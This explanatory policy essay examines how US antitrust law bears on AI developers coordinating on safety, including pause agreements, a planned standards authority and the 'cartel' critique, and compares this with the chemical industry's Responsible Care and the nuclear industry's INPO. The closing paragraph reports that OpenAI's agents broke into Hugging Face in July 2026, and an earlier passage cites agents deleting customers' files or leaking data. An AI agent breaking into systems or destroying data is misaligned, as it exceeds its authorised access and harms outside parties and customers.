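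The Act does not protect agreements to restrict output. If several developers agreed to stop training whenever one of their models crossed a danger threshold, a court could view this as competitors agreeing to hold back a product. Felstead thinks such a pause may be the most useful safety measure available, but also one of the hardest to defend. American law is therefore most favorable to joint research and least favorable to an agreement to pause, which is the promise developers have been most reluctant to make alone.

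Congress extended the Act's protection to standards bodies in 2004, on condition that they are open, balance different interests, offer appeals and work by consensus. An authority that three companies ran by themselves might not qualify. Even if it did, the 2004 change would protect only the authority, not the companies taking part in it.

Developers also have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they considered outdated. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for low-risk projects, including research collaborations that left at least three comparable independent efforts in the field. Joint research by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have met that test, depending on which other companies count as comparable. Meta, Microsoft and xAI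 are comparable in size, but the institute counted no publications from xAI. Felstead suggests that the legal risk may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's released models in 2025.

The companies disagree about whether they need a new law to coordinate on safety standards. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, while OpenAI says developers can coordinate without one. Both positions are reasonable, because the companies may have different agreements in mind. OpenAI is probably right about common tests and incident reports, which resemble what other industries already do, but its view is much less safe to rely on for an agreement to slow down development.

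Several proposals would reduce the antitrust uncertainty. Felstead proposes that Congress allow output restrictions linked to a specific danger, limited in time and open to review. He also points to a 2015 law that exempts the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The quickest remedies need no legislation. The agencies could issue new guidelines, or the Justice Department could review a particular plan in advance. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

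Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the year-end defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress was still arguing over the bill on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so the exemption had not become law. If the final bill leaves it out, its supporters will have to start again in January, in a Congress that Democrats control.

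The accord cannot stop private antitrust lawsuits. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord's clause on regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted, and the clause may well make the Justice Department less likely to sue. But someone has already filed a private suit accusing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. American oil companies once defended their joint buying of surplus petrol by arguing that federal officials had known about and encouraged it. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' approval gives no immunity unless Congress has provided for it. Companies that want to agree on a pause would be unwise to rely on the accord, which is one page long and doesn't mention antitrust.

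### Whether such bodies protect incumbents

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Ferguson may still accept some guidance for companies that collaborate, since he voted in December 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers share his doubts about a waiver.

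The complaint is plausible because a standard can hurt competitors without anyone intending it. A requirement for three months of outside testing costs every company about the same, so it takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. Closed developers may also write rules on the assumption that a company can monitor its users or withdraw a model, which an open-weight developer cannot do. Leaving open-weight developers out at first spares them the cost, but it also gives them no say in rules that may later bind them.

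Supporters can reply that a capability threshold would exempt most small companies, because their models would never reach it. But the founding members would set the threshold, and it would help small companies only if it were fair. Supporters are right that a small developer with a frontier model is as dangerous as a large one and should also be tested. That justifies subsidising the tests, but not letting competitors design them. Hassabis is also right that serious testing needs expensive staff and computing power, which is his reason for industry funding. But companies can pay for a body without controlling it, for example through the levy discussed earlier.

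The best answer to Gomez would be to give outsiders votes. A body that balanced the interests of large developers, small developers, customers and independent researchers would have a better reputation and, under the conditions in the 2004 law, better legal protection. The details that have emerged about the planned authority include possible leaders, but the membership rules are undecided.

Another criticism is that such a body may achieve nothing. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. The experience of two older industries helps show when that happens.

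### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new laws and public hostility, and in 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and transport. All members had to sign up, but they assessed their own progress, and the programme required no outside checks for its first decade.

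Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effects of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the emissions by toxicity, and compared each plant with what was typical for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

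Later research complicates this result. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that joining the programme raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside it. In a companion paper of the same year, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds.

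Who bears the harm may explain both findings. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company has good reason to use what it learns from other members. It has less reason to do so for pollution, which mostly harms the neighbours. By this reasoning, a voluntary AI body should do best with failures that hurt the developer, such as agents that delete a customer's files or leak its data, and worst with harms to outsiders, such as models that help attackers. Much safety research aims to prevent these harms to outsiders.

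### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island, and it relies on inspections. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to watch each plant's operators at work, then grades the plant from 1 to 5. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, which many of them find more uncomfortable than a fine. The grades also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer.

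Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and because federal rules became stricter over the same years.

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure alone was not enough. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left. The owner took INPO's view seriously only once the regulator had acted.

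### Which features the AI bodies share

| | Who takes part | Who checks | Penalty | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Members of the trade association | The company itself | Expulsion, in theory | General pollution law |
| INPO | Every US nuclear operator | Visiting teams of peers | Poor grade, higher premium | Can close a plant |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers in 2024 | Nobody | Loss of membership | None |
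| Standards authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Accredited auditors, perhaps its own testers | Not settled | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies | An internal team and an auditor the company chooses | None | None |

The Frontier Model Forum most resembles early Responsible Care. It has entry conditions and shared guidance, but its members decide how closely to follow the guidance. The accord adds an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade, but the company being audited picks and pays the auditor. The planned authority would borrow regular outside examination from INPO and, like INPO, would have the advantage of dealing with a few large organisations whose executives know each other.

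An AI industry body modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would lack three things that made INPO effective. Membership would not cover the whole industry, no insurer would charge careless members more, and no American regulator could shut down a member that ignored the body's findings. The EU's AI Office is the nearest substitute for the regulator because it can fine developers and order corrections, but it has no formal connection with any of the AI industry's joint research or standards bodies.

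AI developers compete much harder than nuclear operators did. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so a plant manager in Ohio lost nothing by showing a colleague from Georgia how to prevent a shutdown. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Google DeepMind would learn things worth a great deal of money. Elon Musk has nevertheless proposed that competing developers test each other's models before release. Such peer review would need strict limits on what information visitors could take back to their employers, or inspectors who work for the authority and agree not to join a developer for some time afterwards.

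Like nuclear operators, AI developers risk being harmed by each other's mistakes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and 李 reports that this made the plan for an authority more urgent. The break-in thus had some of the effect that Three Mile Island had on plant owners. Anthropic and Google were not responsible for the break-in, but they have good reason to want a say in how OpenAI prevents another.
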